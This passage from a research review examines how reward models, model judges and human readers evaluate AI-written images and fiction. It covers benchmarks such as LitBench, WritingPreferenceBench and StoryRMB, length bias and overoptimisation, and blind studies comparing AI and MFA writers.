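HPSv3, the scorer that was most biased against unconventional requests, was the best of the shared scorers at predicting what individuals liked. The LAION-Aesthetics predictor was barely better than chance. HPSv3 may predict ordinary preferences fairly well and still fail when someone asks for something unusual.

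The personalised scorer beat HPSv3 by only two points on individual users' ratings. Part of that gain could come from training on ratings collected in the same way as the test ratings. But the scorer led by just 0.3 points on the average rating, where knowing the user can't help, so some of the gain probably comes from personal taste. The test had only 27 users, so a difference this small is uncertain.

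Maerten and colleagues also found in a user study that people preferred pictures optimised for them to pictures optimised for someone else. A personalised scorer's advantage should be clearest on pictures that divide people, because a shared score can only get about half the choices right when users split evenly.

Lee, Heo and Lee (2025), in *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation*, chose prompts that were likely to divide people. They had GPT-4o expand each short prompt into four versions with different styles and content, then asked people to rank the resulting pictures, which produced 75 user records. With half credit for ties, PickScore, ImageReward, MPS and HPSv2 predicted users' choices 36% to 52% of the time, no better than guessing.

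That result overstates how weak shared scores are in ordinary use, because the researchers removed prompts that seemed unlikely to produce disagreement. The percentages also suggest that the test had only about 53 comparisons. The same four scorers were right 67% to 70% of the time on another dataset, PASTA. Lee and colleagues report 51% for PickScore on its training dataset, Pick-a-Pic, while its developers reported 70.5% in their own test. This gap is harder to explain, but Lee and colleagues' testing method may put shared scorers at a disadvantage. They report that their personalised model, which writes out criteria for each user before judging, was more accurate than existing methods.

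A personalised scorer could still override a request. Someone who usually likes bright landscapes may want a bleak one for a story, and a scorer that relies too heavily on past ratings would score it too low. Avoiding this requires training data in which people judge pictures against what they asked for, including requests that go against their usual taste.

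## Reward models that score stories

Two tests of reward models for fiction seem to conflict. On LitBench, a set of Reddit stories, the best of the trained reward models matched readers' votes 78% of the time. On WritingPreferenceBench, for which trained annotators rated AI writing, standard reward models matched the annotators' preferences an average of 52.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. The tests used different judges and kinds of text, and only the LitBench models had been trained on examples like those in the test.

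### Reddit votes as labels

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post story ideas and other users write the stories. Readers can upvote each story. *LitBench* pairs stories written for the same idea and treats the one with more upvotes as the readers' choice.

The team filtered the pairs because upvotes also depend on how many people saw a story. They removed stories with fewer than 10 upvotes, fewer than 50 words or more than 2,048 tokens (words or word fragments processed by a language model). In each remaining pair, the losing story had at least 25% fewer upvotes than the winner and was posted earlier. Earlier stories have more time to collect votes, so the winner's lead could not be due to extra time.

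Finally, the team balanced the pairs by length, because the longer story had won 65% of the time. This left a test set of 2,480 pairs posted since 2023 and a training set of 43,827 older pairs. Small reward models trained on less filtered data did worse on the test set, despite having far more examples. Accuracy levelled off at 65% with 395,000 pairs chosen without regard to posting times, and at 70% with 1.03 million pairs that the team had not balanced for length.

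Some noise remains in the labels, since a story can win by 14 upvotes to 10. If 24 readers each picked one of two stories at random, one story would lead by at least four votes more than half the time. This noise lowers the highest agreement a reward model could reach with the labels, but the votes alone aren't enough to tell by how much.

| Scorer | Agreement with votes |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry reward model trained on LitBench | 78% |
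| Generative reward model trained on LitBench, verdict only | 78% |
| Generative reward model trained on LitBench, reasons first | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judge | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 as judge | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 58% |

The best scorer started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so training on the forum's own votes was worth about 20 points.

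The scorer learned to predict one forum's taste. The team read 50 pairs and found that the winners often had a surprising twist or a good joke. One prompt asked for a twist ending in 50 words or fewer. In the winning story, a singer bows to thunderous applause, then opens the shampoo and washes her hair. In the losing story, Satan's final victory over God turns out to be a murder in an asylum. A separate analysis linked winning to characters' inner thoughts, witty dialogue and warm family scenes, and losing to long explanations of an invented world. A simple model using features of this kind picked the winner in only 61% of pairs, so these features explain a small part of the votes. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that timing and an author's reputation also affect votes.

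### Crowd workers and newly generated stories

The team then checked whether the scorer's rankings held for AI-written stories and other readers. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the scorer ranked them. Forty-six crowd workers in the United States and Britain compared the top-ranked story with the bottom-ranked one, with 10 to 13 workers judging each pair. They chose the top-ranked story 56.4% of the time and the bottom-ranked one 43.6%. The first version of the paper, *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), reported 57% and 41%, and described this as a 40% disagreement rate.

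That is a weak result, because the best and worst of 64 stories should be the easiest pair to judge. If there was one pair per prompt, the workers made roughly 400 to 520 judgments. The 95% interval would then run from about 52% to 61%, or wider if the judgments were not independent.

This is a share of individual votes, so it doesn't show how often the scorer matched the majority. The workers may have found the two stories in most pairs almost equally good, or may have clearly preferred the scorer's bottom-ranked story in many pairs.

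### How following length can look like accuracy

Suppose a test has 1,000 pairs of stories and the longer story won in 652 of them, about the same share as in LitBench before balancing. A program that always picks the longer story is right 65% of the time without any information about the plot or the prose. Balancing removes 304 of the pairs in which the longer story won, which leaves 348 of each kind. The program is then right in 348 of 696 pairs, or 50%.

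A trained scorer may combine length with better evidence, which makes the problem harder to detect. Suppose a scorer is right in 90% of pairs when the winner is longer, but only 50% when the winner is shorter. It would score 76% on the original pairs and still score 70% on the balanced ones, despite doing no better than chance when the shorter story is the better one.

Similarly, in LitBench, the small reward model that Fein and colleagues trained without length balancing reached 70% on the balanced test while strongly preferring the longer story in most cases. A scorer cannot earn a high score on a balanced test through length alone, but a biased one can still do fairly well. Separate accuracy figures for pairs won by the longer story and pairs won by the shorter one would reveal the bias. The bias matters most when a scorer is used to train a story generator, because the generator could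 raise its score by padding its stories.

Readers may vote for longer stories because those stories have fuller plots and characters, in which case balancing for length removes some of that real preference along with the bias.

### Trained annotators and AI writing

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, which covers 51 kinds of writing in eight genres, including fiction, résumés, advertising and internet humour. Twenty language models each wrote five answers to every request. An automatic screen removed about 15% of the answers for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or failure to follow the request.

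Eleven annotators with eight hours of training then rated the answers from 0 to 3. A competent but predictable text got 2, and a creative text good enough to publish got 3. A pair entered the test if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and the texts did not differ greatly in length. This produced 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese ones. Only four annotators worked on the English texts, so the English labels reflect the taste of very few people.

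The pairs were not fully matched for correctness and length, although Ying and colleagues describe them that way. The preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. A few very long texts raise the average for the preferred group, but the medians also differ, at 962 and 792 words. A scorer could therefore do somewhat better by favoring longer texts. The rating guide also gives a score of 1 to texts with awkward wording or in the wrong language, and the median score for rejected Chinese texts was 1. Some of these pairs probably differed in basic competence as well as creativity.

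Four standard reward models, which return only a score, averaged 52.7% across the two languages, and fourteen model judges averaged 53.9%. The three generative reward models in the test averaged 64.6%, or 58% without the best one, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B. That model scored 73.3% in Chinese and 81.8% in the other language. The paper's summary compares the 81.8% with the averages for the standard reward models and the judges, as if it were the result for generative reward models as a group.

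The table gives results for all genres together and for fiction alone.

| Scorer | English, all | Chinese, all | English fiction | Chinese fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B (generative) | 81.8% | 73.3% | 89.6% | 86.4% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B (generative) | 62.5% | 62.6% | 58.6% | 71.7% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B (generative) | 56.8% | 50.3% | 57.4% | 56.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B (standard) | 62.6% | 55.6% | 62.9% | 55.9% |
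| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B (standard) | 53.1% | 52.0% | 49.0% | 52.2% |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro (judge) | 68.7% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 79.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge) | 65.7% | 62.7% | 65.7% | 80.2% |
| OpenAI o3, high effort (judge) | 48.1% | 42.0% | 46.7% | 50.6% |

Many of the scorers were not guessing, even though their average was near 50%. Guessing on 1,200 pairs would nearly always give a score between 47% and 53%, so Doubao-1.5-Pro's higher score shows that it shared some of the annotators' taste. OpenAI's o3 scored 42% on 600 Chinese pairs, which is too far below 50% to be chance. It tended to choose the texts that the annotators had rejected, perhaps because it favoured predictable writing, which got low marks under their guide.

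Scores also varied widely by genre. The 14 judges averaged about 66% on Chinese fiction and 53% on English fiction. On Chinese promotional writing, every judge scored below 50%, and the average was about 38%. The overall score is therefore a poor guide to performance on stories, at least in Chinese.

Ying and colleagues emphasise more extreme swings, with individual models scoring from 18.2% to 81.8%. Both figures come from Chinese poetry, where nearly all the published percentages fit a set of only 11 pairs, so the lowest score would be 2 right out of 11 and the highest 9. English scriptwriting, which appears to have 23 pairs, gives slightly better evidence of a shared tendency. Thirteen of the 14 judges scored below 50% there, while none did on English poetry.

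### Why the two tests give different results

Training on similar data accounts for much of the difference. The models that scored 78% were trained on tens of thousands of votes from the same forum, while the standard reward models in WritingPreferenceBench were trained mostly on other kinds of preference data. General reward models are much closer to chance on LitBench too. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six public reward models on LitBench, and they scored from 57% to 70%, averaging 63%.

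Fein and colleagues also ran the reverse test, trying their best scorer on five other collections of writing preferences, which consist largely of AI-generated text and edited drafts. Training on Reddit votes had made the scorer good at predicting those votes, but not at judging writing in general. It scored between 47% and 54% on four of the collections and 67% on the fifth. On LM Arena, one of the five, it scored 53.8% across 1,959 pairs. An untrained Gemma model with 12 billion parameters scored 59.6% on Li and colleagues' WQ-Arena test, which appears to use the same pairs.

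Whether humans or AI wrote the texts probably matters as well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched Reddit votes on human-written stories 73% of the time, but according to the first version of *LitBench*, it did no better than chance on the AI-written stories that the crowd workers compared. WritingPreferenceBench consists entirely of AI writing. Two AI-written stories may resemble each other more than two stories by different forum users, which would give a judge fewer differences to compare.

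The labels also differ because forum readers vote for what they enjoy, while the annotators followed a written guide and rated originality. A clever joke might therefore do better on the forum. Expert and general readers can disagree about the same story, so neither set of labels is a neutral standard.

Ying and colleagues argue instead that standard reward models mainly learn to detect errors, and do badly once errors and length differences are removed. This may be partly right, but length can't explain the gap between the tests, because LitBench controlled for it more strictly. Fein and colleagues also read the losing stories on LitBench and found that bad grammar and incoherence didn't explain most of them. Running the LitBench scorer on WritingPreferenceBench, and training another scorer on annotations like those in WritingPreferenceBench, would show how much of the gap comes from training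 data.

### StoryReward and choosing among several stories

Developers often need a scorer to pick the best of several drafts. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduced StoryRMB, a test of this skill with 1,133 sets of four stories, and a reward model called StoryReward. The best version of StoryReward chose the preferred story 75.0% of the time, compared with 66.3% for GPT-4o and 56.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

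These figures come from choices among four stories, so they are not directly comparable with pairwise agreement. An extension of the Bradley–Terry model gives a rough conversion. In it, the chance of choosing an item is its strength divided by the total strength of all the items. If the three losing stories each have a strength of 1, the winner needs a strength of 9 for a scorer to choose it 75% of the time, since 9 / (9 + 3) = 0.75. In a single pair, the scorer would choose the same winner 9 / (9 + 1), or 90%, of the time. By the same estimate, GPT-4o's result corresponds to about 86%. Both pairwise estimates are well above any result on LitBench.

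The labels may explain why. Four language models first ranked each set of AI-written stories. When their rankings largely agreed, the models chose the winner by majority vote and people checked it. People ranked the stories themselves only when the models strongly disagreed. The labels therefore partly reflect other models' taste, and a person checking a proposed winner may accept a story they might not have chosen themselves.

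Models also supplied most of StoryReward's roughly 100,000 training pairs:

- About 6,000 pairs compare human-written stories by how many readers they had.
- About 30,000 pairs set a human-written story against a version that a model had deliberately made worse.
- About 10,000 pairs compare two AI-written continuations, one by a model that had seen the human author's continuation. That one counted as better.
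- The remaining pairs, about 54,000, contain two AI-written stories, and another model chose the winner.

Only about 6% of the pairs record what readers did. Xia and colleagues report that existing reward models did worse when the preferred story was human-written and the others were AI-written, and that StoryReward did better on these sets. But the human-written story was the preferred one in 30,000 of StoryReward's training pairs, so the model may have learned partly to recognise human writing.

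A second test used human rankings throughout. Llama 3.1 70B wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 story ideas. Two people ranked all 16, and a third settled their disagreements. The test compared StoryReward with five other reward models, one at a time. StoryReward's pick ranked higher in 68% to 75% of cases and lower in 14% to 26%. In the rest, both models picked the same story. This is good evidence that StoryReward selects better stories than those five. The test doesn't show how close StoryReward's picks came to the top of the human ranking, and it left out GPT-4o, which had done better than any of the five on StoryRMB.

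### Whether a scorer should explain its choice

Generative reward models did best on WritingPreferenceBench, but writing out reasons lowered accuracy on LitBench from 78% to 72%. How a model is trained probably matters more than whether it writes out reasons. Fein and colleagues trained their LitBench scorer to imitate explanations written by GPT-4.1, and a scorer can learn to write plausible explanations without learning to judge stories correctly.

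*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared ways of training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to choose the preferred story in pairs from Reddit. Another model labeled the preferred stories, so the results don't measure agreement with people. The Qwen3 model chose the preferred story 60.0% of the time without further training, and 64.7% after training to imitate a larger model's reasoning. It reached 83.2% after training that let it reason freely and rewarded it for correct verdicts.

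WritingPreferenceBench also gives little evidence that reasoning helps by itself. Two of its generative reward models of the same size and family differ by 25 points in English. Ying and colleagues found almost no correlation between reasoning ability and accuracy among the judges.

Rewarding only the verdict has a weakness. There are just two possible answers, so a scorer can be right for bad reasons and have those reasons reinforced. In EnGRICH, Li and colleagues added a reward for the explanation. They began with 12,000 pairs that came with human critiques. A language model turned each critique into a list of key points, and a second system learned to produce such lists for pairs without critiques. A checker then compares the scorer's explanation with the list:

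explanation score = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Here m is the number of points the explanation gets right, u the number it misses and e the number it gets wrong. With three right, one missed and one wrong, the score is 6/9, or 0.67. An error lowers the score more than an omission does. The scorer receives the extra reward only if its verdict is also correct.

On LitBench's Reddit stories, EnGRICH produced a small gain, raising the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model's agreement from 67.0% to 69.6%. Ordinary DPO on the same data mixture reached 69.3%, a difference of about six pairs. EnGRICH's advantage was larger on WQ-Arena, where it scored 65.2% and DPO scored 61.8%. Training only to imitate the human critiques lowered Gemma's LitBench score to 63.8%, consistent with Fein and colleagues' poor results from imitation.

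### Using a scorer to train a writer

A scorer that matches the labels on existing stories may still work poorly for training a generator, because the generator soon produces stories unlike those the scorer learned from. Raychev and colleagues tested this using a reference model in place of human judges, much as Gao and colleagues did in their work on overoptimisation. The reference model, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 trained on 21,000 LitBench pairs, agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of 1,000 other pairs.

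The reference model relabelled a further set of story pairs, and the team trained smaller scorers on those labels. At every size, scorers that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the reference more often than those that gave only a verdict. Agreement with the reference is an indirect measure of agreement with readers. If the 4-billion-parameter reasoning scorer matched the reference 83% of the time and the two made unrelated errors, it would match the original votes only about 69% of the time.

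The team then used the scorers to train story generators from the same Qwen3 family. A generator wrote two stories for a prompt, the scorer picked one, and DPO trained the generator on that choice. The generator then wrote new pairs, so the scorer always judged the generator's latest output. Every ten steps, the team saved a sample of stories, which the reference model later compared to produce Elo ratings.

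Generators trained with the more accurate scorers usually wrote worse stories. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the generator trained with the verdict-only scorer reached a higher peak rating. Its average lead across all eight was 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 67% of head-to-head comparisons. In three of the eight, the difference was within the range expected from chance.

The same thing happened when the team saved a single reasoning scorer at several stages of its training and used each version to train a writer. The version that agreed with the reference 79.2% of the time produced a better writer than a later version that agreed 82.3% of the time.

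Overoptimisation is one possible reason, because a highly accurate scorer can still overrate rare kinds of story. The ratings are consistent with this. Writers trained by reasoning scorers lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for writers trained by verdict-only scorers. One writer fell from a peak of 803 to 501, below the 542 of a writer whose scorer had no special training.

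The comparison can't show that reasoning was the cause, because the training method also differed: the verdict-only scorers learned by imitation and the reasoning scorers by reward. The reference model also gives only a verdict and belongs to the same model family as the scorers. Raychev and colleagues suggest that the verdict-only scorers may share its biases, in which case their writers would get higher ratings without writing better stories.

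Larger scorers generally produced writers that the reference model rated higher, even when the scorer was larger than the writer. Weakening the penalty for moving away from the starting model also raised the ratings, from a peak of 357 points at β = 0.1 to 1,122 at β = 0.002.

These ratings did not reflect a serious loss of variety. In one setting with a verdict-only scorer, 94% of the stories at the writer's peak began with the same line. A scorer that compares two stories for one prompt cannot detect repetition across prompts, though a reader who asked for several stories would quickly notice it.

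Raychev and colleagues also had a different, much larger Qwen3 model compare the two kinds of writer on 80 pairs of stories. It chose the writer trained by the verdict-only scorer in 42 pairs (52.5%, with a 95% interval from 42% to 63%). The advantage measured with the reference model may therefore be specific to that model.

Li and colleagues used EnGRICH to train a general assistant, raising its score on a creative-writing benchmark from 15.2 to 21.4. An assistant trained with a scorer rewarded only for correct verdicts reached 19.2. Another language model, GPT-5.5, graded this benchmark too, so the gain shows that one model rated the new writing higher. Blind comparisons would test whether people also prefer the new writing, provided readers saw several stories from each assistant so they could notice repetition.

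## Readers choosing between AI and professional writers

Readers' own choices measure their tastes more directly than reward models or model judges do. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) showed expert and general readers AI-written and professional passages without saying which was which. The experts strongly preferred human writing to ordinary chatbot prose, while the general readers leaned toward the AI. After the researchers trained the AI on one author's complete works, both groups preferred its writing, though the experts preferred it only narrowly on quality.

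Earlier results had favoured human writers. In 2024, Chakrabarty and a different group of colleagues had professional writers judge stories using a set of creativity tests. Stories by language models passed a tenth to a third as many tests as stories by successful authors, according to *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026).

### Imitating fifty authors

The human writers were 28 people from leading US writing programmes, nearly all of them studying for or holding a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) in creative writing. They earned $75 per excerpt and had no deadline. Each excerpt was at most 450 words long and imitated one of 50 acclaimed authors, from Virginia Woolf to Sally Rooney. The prompt contained 20 passages by the author, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of another real passage, which the writer had to recreate in that style.

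GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same prompt. The team paired each of the 150 human excerpts with one AI excerpt for the same author.

The team also used supervised fine-tuning to train a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors. They bought the author's books, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o summarise each one. They then trained the copy to produce each passage from its summary, leaving the passage used in the test out of the training data. The team paired one excerpt from each fine-tuned model with all three human versions, making 90 pairs.

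The 28 writers also served as the expert readers, but never judged their own work. The 516 general readers were college graduates in the United States and Britain, recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Three experts and about 20 general readers judged each pair. For quality, they chose the better-written excerpt. For style, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the closer imitation.

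### Reading the odds ratios

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. An odds ratio divides one set of odds by another. Here, it divides the odds that readers choose an AI excerpt by the odds that they choose a human one, so 1 means no preference and higher values favour the AI. Because readers had to pick one of the two, the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds:

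odds ratio = (P / (1 − P))²

P is the AI's share of the votes. If the AI gets 58% of the votes, its odds are 0.58/0.42, or 1.38, and the human excerpt's odds are 0.42/0.58, or 0.72. The ratio of these odds is about 1.9, although readers chose the AI only 1.38 times as often as the human excerpt. The formula reproduces the published shares for the fine-tuned models, and the table's shares for the prompted models are estimates from the same formula.

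| AI excerpts and question | Experts: odds ratio | Experts: votes for AI | General readers: odds ratio | General readers: votes for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Prompted, style | 0.16 | 29% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Fine-tuned, quality | 1.87 | 58% | 5.42 | 70% |
| Fine-tuned, style | 8.16 | 74% | 16.65 | 80% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues describe a six- to eight-fold preference among experts for human writing over prompted AI writing. The experts' votes favored human writing by a smaller but still clear margin, between 2.5 and 2.8 to one.

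*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion paper on the same 28 experts, reports that they preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases when the AI text came from prompted models. That is higher than the 73% of votes implied by the odds ratio, possibly because the companion paper counts the majority verdict on each pair rather than individual votes.

The experts' preference for the quality of fine-tuned writing is the least certain result in the table. Its published 95% interval corresponds to between 52% and 63% of votes. That interval accounts for each reader judging several pairs, but not for three experts judging the same pair and usually agreeing. Including their agreement widens it to roughly 49% to 67%. Each AI excerpt also appeared in three pairs, which adds uncertainty. The safer conclusion is that the experts found the fine-tuned writing about as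 good as the MFA writers' work. Their preference for its style is large enough to remain clear after the same correction, as is the general readers' preference for its quality.

### How far readers agreed with one another

When judging the quality of prompted writing, experts agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.41, and general readers at 0.08. This means that two experts chose the same excerpt in roughly 70% to 77% of pairs, depending on how the calculation treats chance agreement. Two general readers chose the same excerpt in about 55% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

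A group of readers can prefer AI writing overall without agreeing about particular texts. If every general reader had chosen by flipping a coin weighted 57% toward the AI excerpt, the group would have shown a highly significant preference for AI and a kappa of zero.

After fine-tuning, experts gave the AI 58% of their votes on quality, and their agreement with one another rose to a kappa of 0.67. The vote was close because they shared firm opinions that favoured the AI in some pairs and the human writer in others, not because they were indifferent. General readers gave the AI 70% of their votes but agreed far less, with a kappa of only 0.12.

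"Human taste" is therefore a poor description of what the AI matched. The experts largely agreed with one another, and prompted AI failed to satisfy them. General readers shared a mild preference but varied a great deal individually. A scorer that always picked the general readers' majority favourite in each prompted pair would still agree with at most about two-thirds of their individual votes.

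Some of that variation may be due to carelessness. The researchers excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, but most adults would need three or four minutes to read two full-length excerpts. However, every reader had to justify each choice in two or three sentences, and the team checked these explanations for generic answers and AI-written text.

The explanations also suggest that the two groups were judging different things. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that general readers mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, often calling an excerpt "easier to follow", while experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. Both groups were told to consider coherence, fluency and effectiveness, which may have suited the general readers' approach. Chatbots produce smooth prose easily, so asking which passage readers would rather continue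 might have given a different result.

### Clichés and AI detectors

Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the reversal among experts to the removal of habits that mark a text as AI-written. Pangram, a commercial AI detector, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. Another detector, GPTZero, flagged 91% of the prompted excerpts and none of the fine-tuned ones.

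With prompted AI, the odds that an expert would choose an excerpt for quality were about 7.5 times lower at a Pangram score of 1 than at a score of 0. This mostly repeats the main result. Pangram gave nearly every human excerpt a score close to 0 and nearly every prompted AI excerpt a score close to 1, so the regression in effect compared human writing with AI writing again. The main result's odds ratio of 0.13 is equivalent to a similar factor, 7.7. The analysis therefore doesn't show that experts disliked the more detectable of two AI excerpts.

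To measure clichés, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.1 list possible ones in each excerpt, and counted only those that two researchers independently marked as real. Cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the link between Pangram's score and experts' choices, and three measured features of style together accounted for 25.4%. After fine-tuning, the cliché share fell to 1.3%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

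Clichés therefore probably contributed to the experts' dislike of prompted AI, but about three-quarters of the link remains unexplained. Voice may explain some of the rest. Experts complained that Gemini's imitation of Junot Díaz was oddly poetic and lacked his mix of Spanish, English and slang. The fine-tuned model's imitation used such language with humour, and they preferred it to the human imitations. When imitating Tony Tulathimutte, whose fiction is often crude, the fine-tuned model dropped the polite tone that prompted GPT-4o had used.

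The change also shows that a model's default output may reveal little about what it can write. Tulathimutte had published only two books, and across the 30 authors, the amount of training text was almost unrelated to how often readers preferred the AI. Fine-tuning may have brought out abilities that GPT-4o already had from pretraining but seldom used after its training as an assistant. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's safe, polite tone to that later training, but they did not test the pretrained model, so this remains a plausible guess.

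### Short passages with the plot supplied

The prompt told every writer and model what happened in the passage, so they had much less to invent. It probably supplied some of the wording too. In the original passage from Colson Whitehead's *The Underground Railroad*, the speaker calls America the grandest delusion of all. One MFA writer and the fine-tuned model both wrote almost the same line.

AI fiction still differs from human fiction in plot and structure, among other things. *StoryScope* (2026) compares stories written for 10,272 prompts, with one story per prompt by a person and five by different language models. It trains a program to tell the human stories from the AI ones using 304 narrative features. After the stories' style was edited, the program still scored 93.9% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and false detections. Fine-tuning a model on an author's sentences might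 fix its style without changing its choices of plot and structure, and readers of a passage with a prescribed plot would not notice.

Chakrabarty and colleagues chose short excerpts partly because the models of the time could not sustain a long narrative without help. They argue that an excerpt isolates the voice and quality that any longer work must sustain. But readers can't tell from an excerpt whether the writing would maintain them at length. A mannerism that works once may become tiresome in a novel, and readers saw only one excerpt from each fine-tuned model.

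Because the task was imitation, readers who chose the AI's version of Margaret Atwood preferred it to an MFA writer's imitation, not to Atwood's own writing. Writers might do better in their own voices, which their training encourages them to develop. The fine-tuned models were also trained on the complete works of the author they imitated, while the writers received 20 passages, though some had presumably read more.

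A second model, GPT-4o, corrected grammar, awkward phrasing and inconsistencies in the fine-tuned excerpts before anyone judged them. The team also generated a new version when an excerpt copied the author's text or left out part of the required content. The MFA writers had unlimited time to revise but no similar editing help. This difference may have helped the AI on a question that mentioned fluency, though it is less likely to explain the large preference for the AI's style.

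All three models date from 2024, and only GPT-4o could be fine-tuned through its developer's service at the time. The finding that experts rejected writing from prompted AI may be out of date, since newer models might write better without fine-tuning. No published study seems to have repeated the full design with 2026 models.

Newer models still have recognisable writing habits. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested whether models could identify the developer behind short stories, news articles and opinion pieces. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for 98% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. But habits that another model can detect may not bother readers.

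### Poems, quizzes and whole stories

The best-known blind test of AI poetry used GPT-3.5, a much weaker model. In 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery reported that non-expert readers could not tell its poems from those by human poets, and rated the AI poems more favourably. This resembles the general readers' response to prompted prose.

One possible reason is that GPT's poems were easier to enjoy. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* summarises work by Walsh and colleagues, who compared 5,760 GPT poems with 3,874 human ones. The GPT poems relied heavily on rhyme, four-line stanzas and regular metre. An untrained reader may like such a poem more than a difficult modern one on first reading, while an expert may find it monotonous. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of Porter and Machery's test with newer models. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026),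 which cites their result, argues that long-form fiction is still difficult for AI.

In March 2026, *The New York Times* ran a much larger but less controlled test, a quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared AI and human passages. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that 54% preferred the AI's writing. For each of the quiz's five pairs, Claude chose a passage by a human author, such as Cormac McCarthy or Ursula Le Guin, and then wrote its own version. The blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) objects that some of the human passages were not especially good, and that readers of modern American poetry would probably recognise one of them.

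Some people may also have tried to identify the human author instead of choosing the passage they liked. A writer for the Cobb County Courier, in *Can Human Writers Compete with Humans Using A.I. To Churn Out Material?*, reported getting "60 percent right". With so many participants, the 54% is precise for those five pairs, but the pairs may not be representative of AI or human writing.

Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University compared three complete short stories from established literary journals with three similar ones by ChatGPT 4.0, according to The Indian Express' *AI-written stories fool readers just fine. It is knowing that ruins it*. In the first experiment, more than 1,600 people each rated one story, and on average they rated the AI stories as better and more absorbing. Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* reports that in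 later experiments, people asked to identify the human story did about as well as chance. Those more familiar with AI did noticeably better.

This is useful evidence that the general readers' preference can extend beyond excerpts. But the AI model was again an old one, and with only three stories on each side, the result may depend heavily on which stories the researchers chose.

The 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize may have provided an unplanned test of expert taste. Online readers alleged that three of the five winning entries were AI-generated, and an AI detector's results supported the claim. A separate check by the prize's publisher was inconclusive. Without knowing who wrote the stories, nobody can use the judges' choices as evidence that experts prefer either AI or human writing.

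### The same text with a different label

The Villanova researchers also varied whether they told readers that a story was by a human or an AI, and sometimes the label was false. Readers gave higher ratings to stories labelled as human-written, whoever had written them, even though they rated the AI's stories higher than the human ones.

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*, reports 16 preregistered experiments on this second effect, with 27,491 participants. Participants read the same poems or stories, but the researchers told some that an AI had written the text and others that a person had. The AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, and the drop was significant in 14 of the 16 experiments.

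*The authenticity penalty*, an article for publishers about the research, reports an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.24, meaning the average rating was 0.24 standard deviations higher under the human label than under the AI label. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen person who saw the human label would give a higher rating than one who saw the AI label about 57% of the time, so the two groups' ratings overlap heavily.

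The researchers tried to remove the penalty for AI attribution by changing the characters, praising the AI's abilities, giving it a name and describing it as a tool used by a person, but none of these changes worked reliably. In one experiment, 1,572 people read prize-winning stories by human authors. Attributing the stories to an AI lowered their ratings, and attributing them to a person working with an AI lowered them by almost the same amount.

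Participants also rated text with an AI label as less authentic, and this difference statistically accounted for about nine-tenths of the drop in ratings. The text may have received lower ratings because it seemed less authentic, but someone who has already decided to dislike a story may also call it inauthentic. Raj pointed out in an interview for Dolan's (2026) *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* that the experiments did not measure the quality of AI writing, because they held the text constant.

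A small effect of labels is easy to miss, which may explain why other results look contradictory. The same three researchers reported no meaningful effect in an early paper, *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023). *Know Your Author* (2026), a preregistered test with two short stories, found no reliable difference. Its average ratings were 4.72 with a human label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with no label.

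In *Know Your Author*, the difference in ratings between stories labelled as human-written and stories labelled as AI-written corresponds to a d of about 0.14. Judging by its statistics, the study had about 250 participants across the three groups, which would give it only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of 0.24, so it is weak evidence against the larger set of experiments. The low rating for unlabelled stories is harder to explain if an AI label makes people like a story less, but that difference could also be due to chance.

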